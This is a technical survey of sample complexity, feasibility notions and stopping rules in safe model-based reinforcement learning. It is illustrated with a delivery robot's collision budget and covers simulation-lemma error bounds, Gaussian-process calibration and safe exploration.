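# Sample complexity and termination guarantees for safe model-based reinforcement learning

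## The learning problem and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. A model-based algorithm uses those observations to estimate how its environment behaves, and plans with that estimate. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep a cost, such as collisions or energy use, below a limit while it pursues its main goal. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) poses five basic questions for the field, one of which is how much data such a program needs before it has a safe way of acting.

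A typical guarantee is that, after a certain amount of data and with high probability, the algorithm has a rule for choosing actions that earns nearly the maximum possible reward and keeps the cost within the limit, or nearly so. The details vary, and two theorems with almost the same wording can give a user very different assurances. For example, if a guarantee covers only the final behaviour, a robot could bump into people for weeks while learning and still satisfy it.

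### A delivery robot with a collision budget

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a reception desk. Its *state* is its location, which can be the depot, the lobby, the service corridor or the desk. An *action* is a choice available in a given state. At the depot, the robot can choose to go to the lobby or the corridor. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. One delivery is an *episode*. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

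The lobby is quick but crowded. A delivery through it earns a reward of 1, and the robot bumps into somebody with probability 0.30. A bump counts as a cost of 1. The corridor is slow and quiet, with a reward of 0.6 and a bump probability of 0.05. The owner sets a limit of 0.10 expected bumps per delivery.

The robot does not know the two collision probabilities, but it can estimate them by counting. Suppose it has bumped into someone on 14 of 50 trips through the lobby and on 5 of 100 trips through the corridor. Its estimates are then 0.28 and 0.05. The corridor estimate is correct, and the lobby estimate is slightly too low. A table of such frequencies for every state and action is a learned *transition model*. Researchers call a problem *tabular* if it is small enough for such a table. Speeds and joint angles vary continuously, so no table can list all their values. Algorithms for physical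 systems fit a function instead, often a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error estimate at every input.

### The constrained Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process (MDP) the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c and a limit b to the reward r:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le b .$$

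π is the policy, and the expectation averages over the random outcomes when the robot follows π. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 monograph, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, on controllers that minimise one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. Some work replaces the fixed horizon with a process that runs forever and multiplies the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then takes the place of the horizon. The direction of the constraint also varies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) requires a second reward of at least b, whereas the formula above requires a cost of at most b, so a higher b is a stricter limit in that paper.

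The robot's best policy is to choose its route at random. Always taking the lobby breaks the limit, while always taking the corridor earns 0.6 and incurs only half of the allowed collision cost. If the robot sends a share p of deliveries through the lobby, the average collision cost is 0.05 + 0.25p, which reaches the limit of 0.10 at p = 0.2 and earns 0.68. An ordinary MDP never requires randomization, because at least one of its best policies is deterministic.

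An optimal policy for a CMDP needs little randomness. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a controller with K constraints never has to randomise in more than K states. For discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. With a single constraint, it is therefore enough to randomise between two actions in one state.

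A more awkward difference is that constraints can break Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever it starts. Ordinary planning methods work backwards from the last step and depend on this principle. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when the constraints are on expected frequencies, a problem's only optimal policy can violate it. This happens because all the routes share one budget, so how careful the robot should be in the lobby depends partly on how much cost the policy incurs in the corridor, even though the robot is not in the corridor.

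*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) names linear programming and Lagrange multipliers as the two usual ways around this. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty per unit of cost that the planner subtracts from the reward. In the robot's case the right penalty is 1.6 per bump, which makes the lobby worth 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 and the corridor 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, a tie. With any lower penalty the planner always prefers the lobby, and with any higher one the corridor, so the penalty alone never yields the 20% mixture. The planner has to build the mixture itself, and Vaswani and colleagues do so by averaging the policies from a sequence of penalized problems.

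### Expected cost and the cost of a single run

The constraint applies to the average cost over all possible deliveries. The robot's best policy bumps into somebody on one delivery in ten, and each of those deliveries has a cost of 1, ten times the limit of 0.10. The policy's average cost is 0.10, which meets the limit exactly.

Averages also don't show how severe each failure is. A heavier robot might complete 98 of every 100 deliveries without incident and hit five people on each of the other two. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so it also meets the limit.

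Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* considers both a limit on the expected return and a limit on the probability that a single return violates the constraint. Gu and colleagues write the probabilistic version as a requirement that the total cost of a run stay at or below b with probability at least η. With η = 0.95, the light robot fails because only 90% of its runs are clean, and the heavy robot passes with 98%. An owner who cares about the worst day would not be happy with that outcome either, because the requirement doesn't limit the cost of the remaining 2% of runs.

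Most of the theory uses expectations, partly because a learner can hope to predict them. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Policy Certificates* that, because the environment is random, one cannot in general accurately predict the total reward of a single episode, only its mean. In this field's theorems, "zero constraint violation" usually means that the policy's expected cost is at most b, so a robot with that guarantee may still bump into people regularly.

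### Close enough, and how often

No finite amount of data can determine the bump probabilities exactly, so every guarantee includes an error ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples or episodes that suffice for this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) traces the PAC idea to Leslie Valiant's theory of classification and surveys its later development.

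The failure probability δ bounds the chance that a robot finishes learning with a policy that misses the stated target. If 100 identical robots learned separately in 100 identical buildings with δ = 0.05, on average at most five would end up with such a policy. The chance of a bump on a given delivery is a separate quantity, and a robot whose policy meets the target may still bump into things.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. By this bound, about 4,600 crossings suffice to estimate the lobby's bump probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 suffice for 0.01, so halving the error quadruples the data needed. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only roughly doubles it. Steier finds the same two factors, 1/ε² for the error and log(1/δ) for the confidence, in nearly every bound in the survey, multiplied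 by a power of the horizon and by terms for the size of the problem and how the data arrived.

When there is a cost limit b, "within ε of the best" doesn't specify whether the returned policy may exceed the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives the two standard readings. Both require J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − ε, where π̂ is the returned policy and π* is the best policy that respects b. *Relaxed feasibility* allows J_c(π̂) ≤ b + ε, whereas *strict feasibility* requires J_c(π̂) ≤ b.

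The robot's model is slightly wrong, with 0.28 in place of 0.30, so the robot concludes that it can send 21.7% of deliveries through the lobby. That policy's true expected cost is 0.104. With ε = 0.02, the policy satisfies relaxed feasibility comfortably but fails strict feasibility.

The usual fix is to give the planner a smaller budget than the real one. Call the planner's limit b′ and the amount of tightening Δ = b − b′. With b′ = 0.09, the same wrong model leads to a lobby share of 17.4%, a true cost of 0.093 and a reward of 0.67. The policy is now strictly feasible and loses only 0.01 in reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) applies the same method to problems that score the long-run average per step. For relaxed feasibility, the planner's limit can instead be higher than b, and Liu, Li and Yang set it slightly higher.

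The planner can tighten the limit by at most the *Slater gap* ζ, which is the limit minus the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. For the robot, ζ is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the owner lowered the limit to 0.06, the gap would shrink to 0.01. Tightening by 0.01 would then confine the robot to the corridor, and tightening by 0.02 would leave no permissible policy. A problem with a small gap therefore needs a more accurate model to achieve strict feasibility, and Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra samples this requires.

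### Asking a simulator, or learning by acting

Sample counts also depend on where the samples come from. A *generative model* is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. Vaswani and colleagues assume one, and their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair. The alternative is to learn online, by acting. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) calls this the forward model, in which the learner has to follow the system's trajectory and can choose only the action.

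Simulator access and online interaction differ most in places that are hard to reach. Suppose the lobby has a side door that is open on one crossing in 200. An engineer with a simulator can put the robot in front of the open door 1,000 times. In the real building, that would take about 200,000 crossings. The units also differ, since a simulator query gives one step and an online episode gives H steps, each starting where the previous one ended.

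Theorems for generative models cover only the returned policy, not what happens during sampling, because a simulated collision hurts nobody. They also assume that the simulator samples from the true transition probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a robot working among people.

### Safety during learning

For a robot that learns in the building, strict feasibility is not enough, because it covers only the last policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many algorithms for CMDPs are safe only once they have converged and may break the constraint before that. *Safety during learning* is the stronger property. In the form that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give it, the policies π₁, …, π_K of all K episodes must satisfy

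$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_k)\le b \ \text{ for every } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

A weaker measure sums each policy's expected cost minus the limit, so episodes below the limit offset those above it. Under that measure, a robot that alternates between policies of expected cost 0.05 and 0.15 has a total violation of zero, even though half of its deliveries use an unsafe policy. A bound on "constraint violation" can refer to either measure, so a reader has to check which one it uses.

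Safety in every episode is impossible to guarantee without some prior knowledge, because the robot has no data in the first episode. Consider a second building in which the lobby and the corridor have swapped bump probabilities. Before its first delivery, the robot cannot tell which building it is in. If it takes the lobby with probability p, its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25p in the first building and 0.30 − 0.25p in the second. To stay within the limit of 0.10, it needs p ≤ 0.2 in the first building and p ≥ 0.8 in the second. No p meets both conditions, so any algorithm is unsafe in at least one of the buildings.

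The robot therefore needs some information before it starts learning. Bura and colleagues assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and lies below the limit, and remark that knowing a safe policy is necessary if the constraint must always hold. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) obtain zero violation in every episode when the learner is given a strictly safe policy. When the learner knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, they obtain a total violation that stays below a constant however long learning continues. Vignola and colleagues call safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge, and start from a rough model of the dynamics with a known bound on its error. They also require at least one policy that is safe by a fixed margin in every system the bound allows.

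The margin matters as much as the policy, because it determines how much the robot can explore. Suppose the robot knows that the corridor averages 0.05 bumps per delivery, but knows only that a lobby crossing involves at most one bump. In the worst case, every crossing ends in a bump, and sending a share q of deliveries through the lobby gives an average of 0.05 + 0.95q bumps per delivery. This stays within the limit of 0.10 up to q ≈ 0.053, so the robot can safely try the lobby on about one delivery in 19 from the first day. If the corridor already averaged 0.10, the robot could never safely try the lobby.

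This caution slows learning. If the robot crosses the lobby on only one delivery in 19, it would need more than 87,000 deliveries to make the 4,600 crossings computed earlier, although a sensible algorithm would raise that share as its estimate improved. The guarantee also depends on the prior knowledge being correct. If the corridor's true cost is 0.12, the robot is unsafe from the start.

### Three ways to finish

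Sample complexity sounds like an answer to the question of when to stop. Often it is not.

The simplest approach is to fix the number of samples in advance. The user chooses ε and δ, a formula gives the number, and the algorithm collects that many samples, plans once and returns a policy. For example, the robot's engineers might run 5,000 simulated crossings of each route and then install the policy. Vaswani and colleagues use this approach. The drawback is that an easy building takes as many samples as a difficult one of the same size, because the formula has to cover the hardest problem of that size.

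Other theorems bound the number of bad episodes, those in which the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. If the bound is 1,000, the owner of a robot that has made 40,000 deliveries knows that at least 39,000 of them used good policies, but not whether tomorrow's will. Dann and colleagues criticize such bounds for not showing when the mistakes occur. The same is true of bounds on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. A regret of 200 over 10,000 deliveries might be a loss of 0.02 on each, or a loss of 0.2 on 1,000 of them. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) introduces Uniform-PAC, a criterion that bounds the number of bad episodes for every ε at once and implies a regret bound, but it doesn't show when the bad episodes occur either.

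A bound on the number of bad episodes sometimes gives a fixed number of episodes after which an algorithm can stop and return a good policy. In a proof in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020), an algorithm that has at most T bad episodes runs for 2T + 1 episodes and returns the policy it played most often. This works because most of the episodes are good and each problem in the proof has either a single good policy or no bad ones. If a problem has many good policies, the good episodes may be split among them, and a bad policy played T times can be the one played most often.

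The remaining possibility is for the algorithm to check after each episode whether it has learned enough from its data to stop. The robot, for example, would stop experimenting on the first evening when its current policy would be good in every building still consistent with its records. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the rule for collecting data with a stopping rule of this kind, and the agent returns its policy when it stops. Policy certificates are similar. Before each episode, the algorithm of Dann and colleagues gives an upper bound on how far its policy is from the best, and a user can stop as soon as that bound is small enough.

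A stopping test needs a proof that the policy is good if the test triggers and a proof that the test eventually triggers. The first alone is worth little, since a test that never triggers satisfies it trivially. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) includes the second in its definition of PAC by requiring that the algorithm stop with probability one. To know how long that will take, the user also needs a bound on the number of episodes before stopping.

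*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives such a test for problems without a cost limit. Its algorithm keeps drawing random models that fit the data, looking for one in which its candidate policy is not near-optimal, and stops if it finds none within a preset number of draws. A cost limit makes the task harder because the learner may collect data only with policies that are already safe, and those policies may not produce the data needed to tell whether the candidate is near-optimal. Vignola and colleagues nevertheless aim for a safe policy in every episode, termination after a finite number of episodes, and a near-optimal return at the end, all in continuous systems.

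## How errors in the learned model become errors in reward and cost

The delivery robot made only one real decision per episode, so a small error in its model caused only a small error in its cost forecast. With twenty decisions, each error also changes which states the robot reaches next, so the errors accumulate, and a sample complexity theorem has to bound their total effect.

### Known states

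Until around 2000, proofs for general MDPs were mostly asymptotic. Q-learning, for example, converges to the optimal values if it visits every state infinitely often, but this guarantee can't be used to decide when to stop. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) gave a finite bound for a learner that explores an unknown environment without being able to reset it. Their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), has no cost limit.

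In an unknown state, E³ takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes *known* once E³ has tried every action there m times, because its estimated transition probabilities are then accurate with high probability. In a known state, E³ plans with a reduced model that contains the known states and one extra state, which represents all unknown states, gives no reward and cannot be left. E³ computes two policies for the next H steps, one that maximizes expected reward in the reduced model and one that maximizes the probability of reaching the extra state.

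At least one of these policies is always useful. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that no policy in the reduced model comes within α of the best H-step reward in the real environment. The best policy in the real environment must then earn at least α in expected reward on paths that leave the known states. No path earns more than H, so this policy leaves the known states with probability at least α/H, and the exploring policy is at least as likely to leave them.

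For the robot without a collision limit, suppose the lobby is the only unknown state. In the reduced model, the robot can earn 0.6 through the corridor, while the best real policy earns 1. The robot cannot get within α = 0.3 of that by staying in known states, so some policy must reach the lobby with probability at least 0.3.

This limits the data needed, by a pigeonhole argument. The learner can spend at most S·A·m steps in unknown states before every state is known. Each attempt to explore succeeds with probability at least α/H, so a new visit takes at most H/α attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at most H steps. The expected number of steps spent on exploration is therefore at most about S·A·m·H²/α. E³ may stop well before that, since it never has to learn parts of the environment it doesn't need. In the version for discounted rewards, it halts and outputs a policy whose value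 from the current state is within ε of the best. Kearns and Singh first prove this for a learner that knows the optimal value in advance, and then remove the assumption.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merges the two plans into one. In its model, every unfamiliar action earns the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The learner follows the best plan in this optimistic model. If the plan leads to unfamiliar actions, the learner gains data, and if it avoids them, the plan is close to optimal in reality. The learner doesn't have to know which will happen, which matters in the two-player games the paper also covers, where an opponent can block a deliberate attempt to explore.

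Neither algorithm is acceptable for a robot among people, because both send it where it has the least data, regardless of what happens there. Safe learning needs a different way to explore, but it can keep the part of the argument showing that trying each action m times gives a forecast with a known error bound.

### The simulation lemma

Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the estimated ones. We measure the error at each state-action pair by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Estimating a bump probability of 0.30 as 0.28 gives an L1 distance of 0.04, since the probability of no bump is also off by 0.02. Suppose this distance is at most e for every pair.

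Fix a policy π and a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Write V_h(s) for the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode when the robot is in state s, and V̂_h(s) for the model's forecast of the same quantity. After the last step both are zero. The immediate reward is the same in both, so it cancels, and for the action a that the policy takes,

$$\hat V_h(s)-V_h(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

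The first sum is the new error made at this step. The second is the error from later steps, averaged over where the robot really goes. Applying the same equation to the second sum again and again, up to the end of the episode, leaves only new errors:

$$\hat V_1(s_1)-V_1(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s'|s_h,a_h)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

At step h there are H − h steps left, so V̂_{h+1} lies between 0 and H − h. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the constant (H − h)/2 from V̂_{h+1} doesn't change the inner sum. What remains is at most (H − h)/2 in size, and the inner sum is at most e(H − h)/2. Adding up over all steps gives the *simulation lemma*:

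$$\big|\hat V_1(s_1)-V_1(s_1)\big|\;\le\; e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}.$$

With H = 20 the bound is 95e, so guaranteeing a forecast error below 1, on a scale from 0 to 20, requires e below about 0.0105. The bound grows with H² because the model can err at each of the H steps, and each error can affect all the steps that remain.

The same model also predicts the expected cost of every policy, with the same error bound and no more transition data, if cost lies between 0 and 1 per step. This is because the derivation doesn't depend on reward being desirable. The bound holds for all policies at once because e describes only the model. It must hold for all of them because the planner picks its policy after seeing the data, and will tend to pick one that the model makes look better than it is.

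Let η denote the bound eH(H − 1)/4. If the planner uses the budget b′ = b − η, every policy it accepts has a true cost of at most b. Every policy with a true cost of at most b − 2η passes the planner's test, so the planner is guaranteed to find an acceptable policy if the Slater gap ζ is at least 2η. The policy it returns has a reward within 2η of the best among policies that cost at most b − 2η. For relaxed feasibility, the planner can use the budget b + η, so that the best policy with a true cost of at most b still passes. The returned policy then exceeds the limit b by at most 2η and loses at most 2η in reward.

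### From an error tolerance to a sample count

After n independent samples of the next state from one state-action pair, the standard L1 concentration inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P-P\|_1\ge e\big)\;\le\;(2^S-2)\,e^{\,-n e^2/2},$$

where the e with an exponent is the base of the natural logarithm. The factor 2^S is there because the L1 distance is twice the largest error on any set of next states, and S states form 2^S sets. Solving for n at failure probability δ gives

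$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2}{e^2}\Big(\ln(2^S-2)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With 10 states, δ = 0.001 per pair and e = 1/95, this is 18,050 × 13.84, or about 250,000 samples per pair. If each state has four actions, there are 40 pairs, which need about 10 million samples in total. The chance that any of the 40 estimates has an error above e is at most 4%.

An error bound of 1 may still be too loose for a cost limit. If the owner allows 2 expected collisions per episode, the planner can accept only policies with at most 1 expected collision under the learned model. Because the model may overestimate collisions by 1, only a policy with no collisions is certain to be accepted. Reducing the error bound to 0.1 takes 100 times as much data, about 25 million samples per state-action pair.

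The thresholds for R-max and E³, both from 2002, were much higher. For R-max, the main term is (4·S·H·R_max/ε)³, where R_max is the largest reward per step and ε is the error in average reward per step. With the same 10 states and 20 steps, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, an action becomes known only after about 4 trillion tries. This ε allows a total error of 1 over the episode. The threshold for E³ grows with the fourth power of both S·H/ε and the largest possible return.

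The fourth power in the E³ bound comes from its proof, in which Kearns and Singh compare the probability of each whole path in the two models. A path's probability is a product of H transition probabilities, so relative errors compound, and the relative error for a rare transition can be enormous. The proof therefore sets aside all paths that use a rare transition and shows that they contribute little. For the remaining paths, it requires the error in the transition probabilities to shrink with the square of ε/(S·H). The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that error, and so with the fourth power of S·H/ε. Kearns and Singh wanted a polynomial bound and claimed theirs was the best possible only "modulo the degree" of the polynomial.

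### Lower counts from variance

The L1 argument also requires more data than necessary, because it relies on an accurate estimate of the whole distribution of next states, while the forecast depends only on the average of V̂_{h+1} over that distribution. If the robot may end up on the left or the right of the reception desk and both positions are equally good, a wrong estimate of the split doesn't affect the forecast. Liu, Li and Yang attribute the extra factors in earlier bounds for online CMDPs to this step.

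Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of that number. For a fixed function V with values between 0 and H, the error in its estimated average is, up to constants, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{H\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of states, because it doesn't have to cover every set of next states. Summing over an episode tightens it further, because the variances contributed by the individual transitions sum to at most the variance of the total reward. That variance is at most H²/4 when the total is between 0 and H, so the square roots of the transition variances sum to at most H^{3/2}/2, which is about 45 for H = 20.

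For a policy chosen before the data is collected, the leading term of the variance-based bound gives about (H³/2)·ln(2H/δ) samples per state-action pair for an error of 1. In the example, that is roughly 42,000, compared with 250,000 from the L1 bound. The difference grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states, the L1 count rises to 12.6 million, while the variance-based count is still roughly 42,000.

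The planner chooses the policy after the data comes in, so the function V̂_{h+1} depends on the same samples that the proof uses to estimate its average. Without a cost limit, this dependence is manageable because the planner works backwards from the last step. If it estimates each step's transitions separately, its values from step h + 1 onwards don't use the estimates for step h. A shared cost budget removes this separation, because a change in the estimates for step 3 can change what the planner does at step 15. Liu, Li and Yang restore the separation by replacing the budget with a penalty on cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Once the multiplier is fixed, the planner can work backwards again. They round the multiplier to a finite grid so that the proof can cover every value it might take.

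### Gaussian processes and calibrated error bands

A robot arm with continuous positions and speeds never visits exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count visits. In an early method called metric-E³, Langford and colleagues assume a distance between states and replace the number of states with a covering number, roughly the number of small neighbourhoods needed to cover the space. Dividing each of four coordinates into 20 intervals already gives 160,000 neighbourhoods.

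Most later work on continuous systems assumes more structure. The next state is

$$x'=f(x,a)+w,$$

where f is an unknown function and w is random noise, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner has to estimate f, and a Gaussian process does so from noisy observations. It starts from a prior guess μ and a *kernel* k(z, z′), which expresses how closely the values of f at the inputs z = (x, a) and z′ are related. After n observations y at inputs Z, the prediction for one coordinate of the next state and its variance are

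$$\mu_n(z)=\mu(z)+k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big(y-\mu(Z)\big),\qquad u_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

Here k_n(z) lists the kernel values between z and the inputs in the data, and K_n holds the kernel values between each pair of those inputs. The predicted uncertainty u_n measures epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. It depends on which inputs the learner measured, not on the values it observed. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and σ is 0.1. One measurement at z reduces the uncertainty there from 1 to about 0.1. At a neighbouring input with a kernel value of 0.9, the uncertainty falls only to 0.445. Repeating the measurement at z would never bring it below 0.436, so the learner must measure elsewhere to reduce it further.

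For a safety proof, the uncertainty has to be a reliable bound on the error. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f stays within β_n·u_n(z) of the prediction at every input, in every coordinate and at every stage of learning. Vignola and colleagues use the width

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(d/\delta)\big)},$$

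where d is the number of state coordinates. B is a limit, known in advance, on how complicated the difference between f and the prior guess may be, as the kernel measures it. With B = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.05 and Γ_n = 20, the band is about eight standard deviations wide on each side, where a statistician would use two for a single prediction. That is the price of a band that must hold everywhere and always.

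Γ_n is the *information gain*, the most that n observations can teach the model:

$$\Gamma_n=\max_{|Z|\le n}\ \tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\sigma^{-2}K_Z\big).$$

With 1,000 observations and the same prior variance and noise as before, Γ is 5.8 if the kernel treats f as a single unknown constant, and about 2,300 if it treats the values at different inputs as unrelated. Common kernels give values between these extremes. *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a model with a finite number of known features, Γ grows in proportion to that number and only logarithmically with the number of observations. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes a very smooth f, Γ grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of observations.

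The slow growth of Γ_n plays the same role here as the pigeonhole argument does in E³. The squared uncertainties at the inputs the learner visits add up to at most a constant times Γ_n. If Γ_n grows much more slowly than n, the learner cannot keep visiting inputs where its model is uncertain.

All of this requires a kernel or features that can represent the real system. Kakade and colleagues tested a variant of their algorithm with generic random features on standard simulated tasks, and it did well on simple ones, such as an inverted pendulum. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose foot repeatedly strikes the ground, it scored about −1,000, while the same kind of planner with the true model scored about 3,000. In a task where an arm and hand must pick up an object, it made no progress with random features but succeeded within 10 attempts with features built from six physics simulators. If the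 kernel is poorly chosen or B is too small, the error bands can be too narrow without any warning, and a safety guarantee that relies on them then fails.

### The lemma with Gaussian noise

The simulation lemma carries over to continuous states because of the noise. Suppose two models f and f′ predict next states that are a distance m apart. Adding the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each prediction gives two distributions with the same shape and centres m apart. If m is much smaller than σ, the distributions almost coincide. For example, if σ is 10 cm and m is 1 mm, the expected value of any function of the next state differs between the two models by at most 1% of that function's range, however abruptly the function changes.

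The rest of the proof follows the tabular one. Vignola and colleagues write the difference between the two returns as a sum of one-step differences along a trajectory of f. They then bound each with a lemma from Kakade and colleagues on pairs of Gaussians. For any reward or cost g between 0 and G_max per step,

$$\big|J_g(\pi,f)-J_g(\pi,f')\big|\;\le\;H\,G_{\max}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\|f'(x_h,a_h)-f(x_h,a_h)\|}{\sigma}\Big].$$

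With H = 20, G_max = 1 and an error of m at every step, the bound is 400m/σ, so guaranteeing a gap below 1 requires m to be less than 1/400 of the noise level σ. Part of this bound is slack, because the proof multiplies each step's error by the full episode length H, while the tabular derivation multiplies it by half the number of steps that remain. The L1 distance between the two distributions is at most 0.8m/σ, so the tabular argument would give 95 × 0.8m/σ, or about 76m/σ.

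Kakade and colleagues give a version of the bound that adapts to the policy by replacing the worst possible total, H·G_max, with the root mean square of the policy's actual total cost. If a policy usually has few collisions and its root mean square is 1 instead of 20, the bound falls from 400m/σ to 20m/σ. This version covers the case that matters for safety, where the true cost exceeds the forecast. However, the root mean square depends on the true dynamics, so the learner cannot compute it directly.

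A corollary in the work of Vignola and colleagues gives a bound that the learner *can* compute. If f lies within the error bands of a Gaussian process with mean μ_n, then

$$\big|J_g(\pi,f)-J_g(\pi,\mu_n)\big|\;\le\;\frac{H\,G_{\max}\,\beta_n}{\sigma}\;\min\big\{J_{u_n}(\pi,f),\,J_{u_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\big\},$$

where J_{u_n} is the expected total of the predicted uncertainty along an episode, combined over the coordinates. The learner can obtain J_{u_n}(π, μ_n) by simulating the policy in its own model. The bound is also specific to each policy, whereas the tabular e had to hold for every state-action pair. A policy that stays in well-measured regions has a reliable cost forecast even if the model is hopeless elsewhere, so the learner needs only a small safety margin for it. The margins are still demanding in absolute terms. With β_n = 8.1 and H = 20, an error bound of 1 requires the uncertainty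 at a typical step to be about 1/3,250 of the noise level.

### When the noise is not Gaussian

An alternative proof relies on continuity. Run both models with the same random noise, and suppose that under the policy, one step of the dynamics increases the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, the Lipschitz constant. The distance D_h between the two trajectories then satisfies D_{h+1} ≤ L·D_h + m, and after h steps it is at most

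$$m\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1}.$$

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.5, a 1 mm model error at each step can accumulate to 4.4 metres in 19 steps. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the total reward over 20 steps can be off by about 13. For the same model error and noise of 10 cm, the Gaussian bound is 4. Doubling the horizon to 40 steps multiplies the Gaussian bound by four and the Lipschitz bound by more than 3,000. Vignola and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz argument could extend their analysis to a broader class of noise, but the sample complexity would then grow exponentially with the horizon. The dynamics, policies, reward and cost would also all have to be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision.

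The Gaussian bound is sometimes the worse of the two. With L = 1, trajectories drift apart only linearly, and the same 1 mm error changes the total reward by at most 0.19. The Gaussian bound also grows as the noise shrinks, even though a precise, stable machine is easier to predict than a shaky one. If the noise is 1 mm instead of 10 cm, the bound rises from 4 to 400, although the total reward cannot exceed 20.

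## Growing a set of states known to be safe

The error bounds so far apply to an episode's total cost, so low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one. Some limits, however, must hold in every state the learner visits. For example, a rover can tip over on a steep slope no matter how carefully it drove beforehand. Before each move, the learner has to judge whether the next state is safe and whether it could get out of that state again.

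### Being able to get home

Exploration theorems usually assume *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started. The paper defines safety as preserving the ability to return to the starting state.

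Their learner has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploring policy π_o until a recall signal arrives at a random time T. Then it switches to a return policy π_r. The exploring policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\text{belief}}\Big[\Pr\big(\pi_r\text{ reaches }s_0\text{ from }s_T\;\big|\;P,\pi_o\big)\Big]\;\ge\;p .$$

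A level of 0.98 therefore allows a 2% chance of being stranded.

A single return policy must work in every environment the learner considers possible. Suppose two staircases lead towards home and one ends in a pit, but the learner doesn't know which. Each possible environment has a safe route home, but the learner has only a one-half chance of choosing it.

Averaging the possible environments into one model doesn't work either. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the only door home always opens and a 0.2 probability that it never does. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home, though its actual chance is only 0.8.

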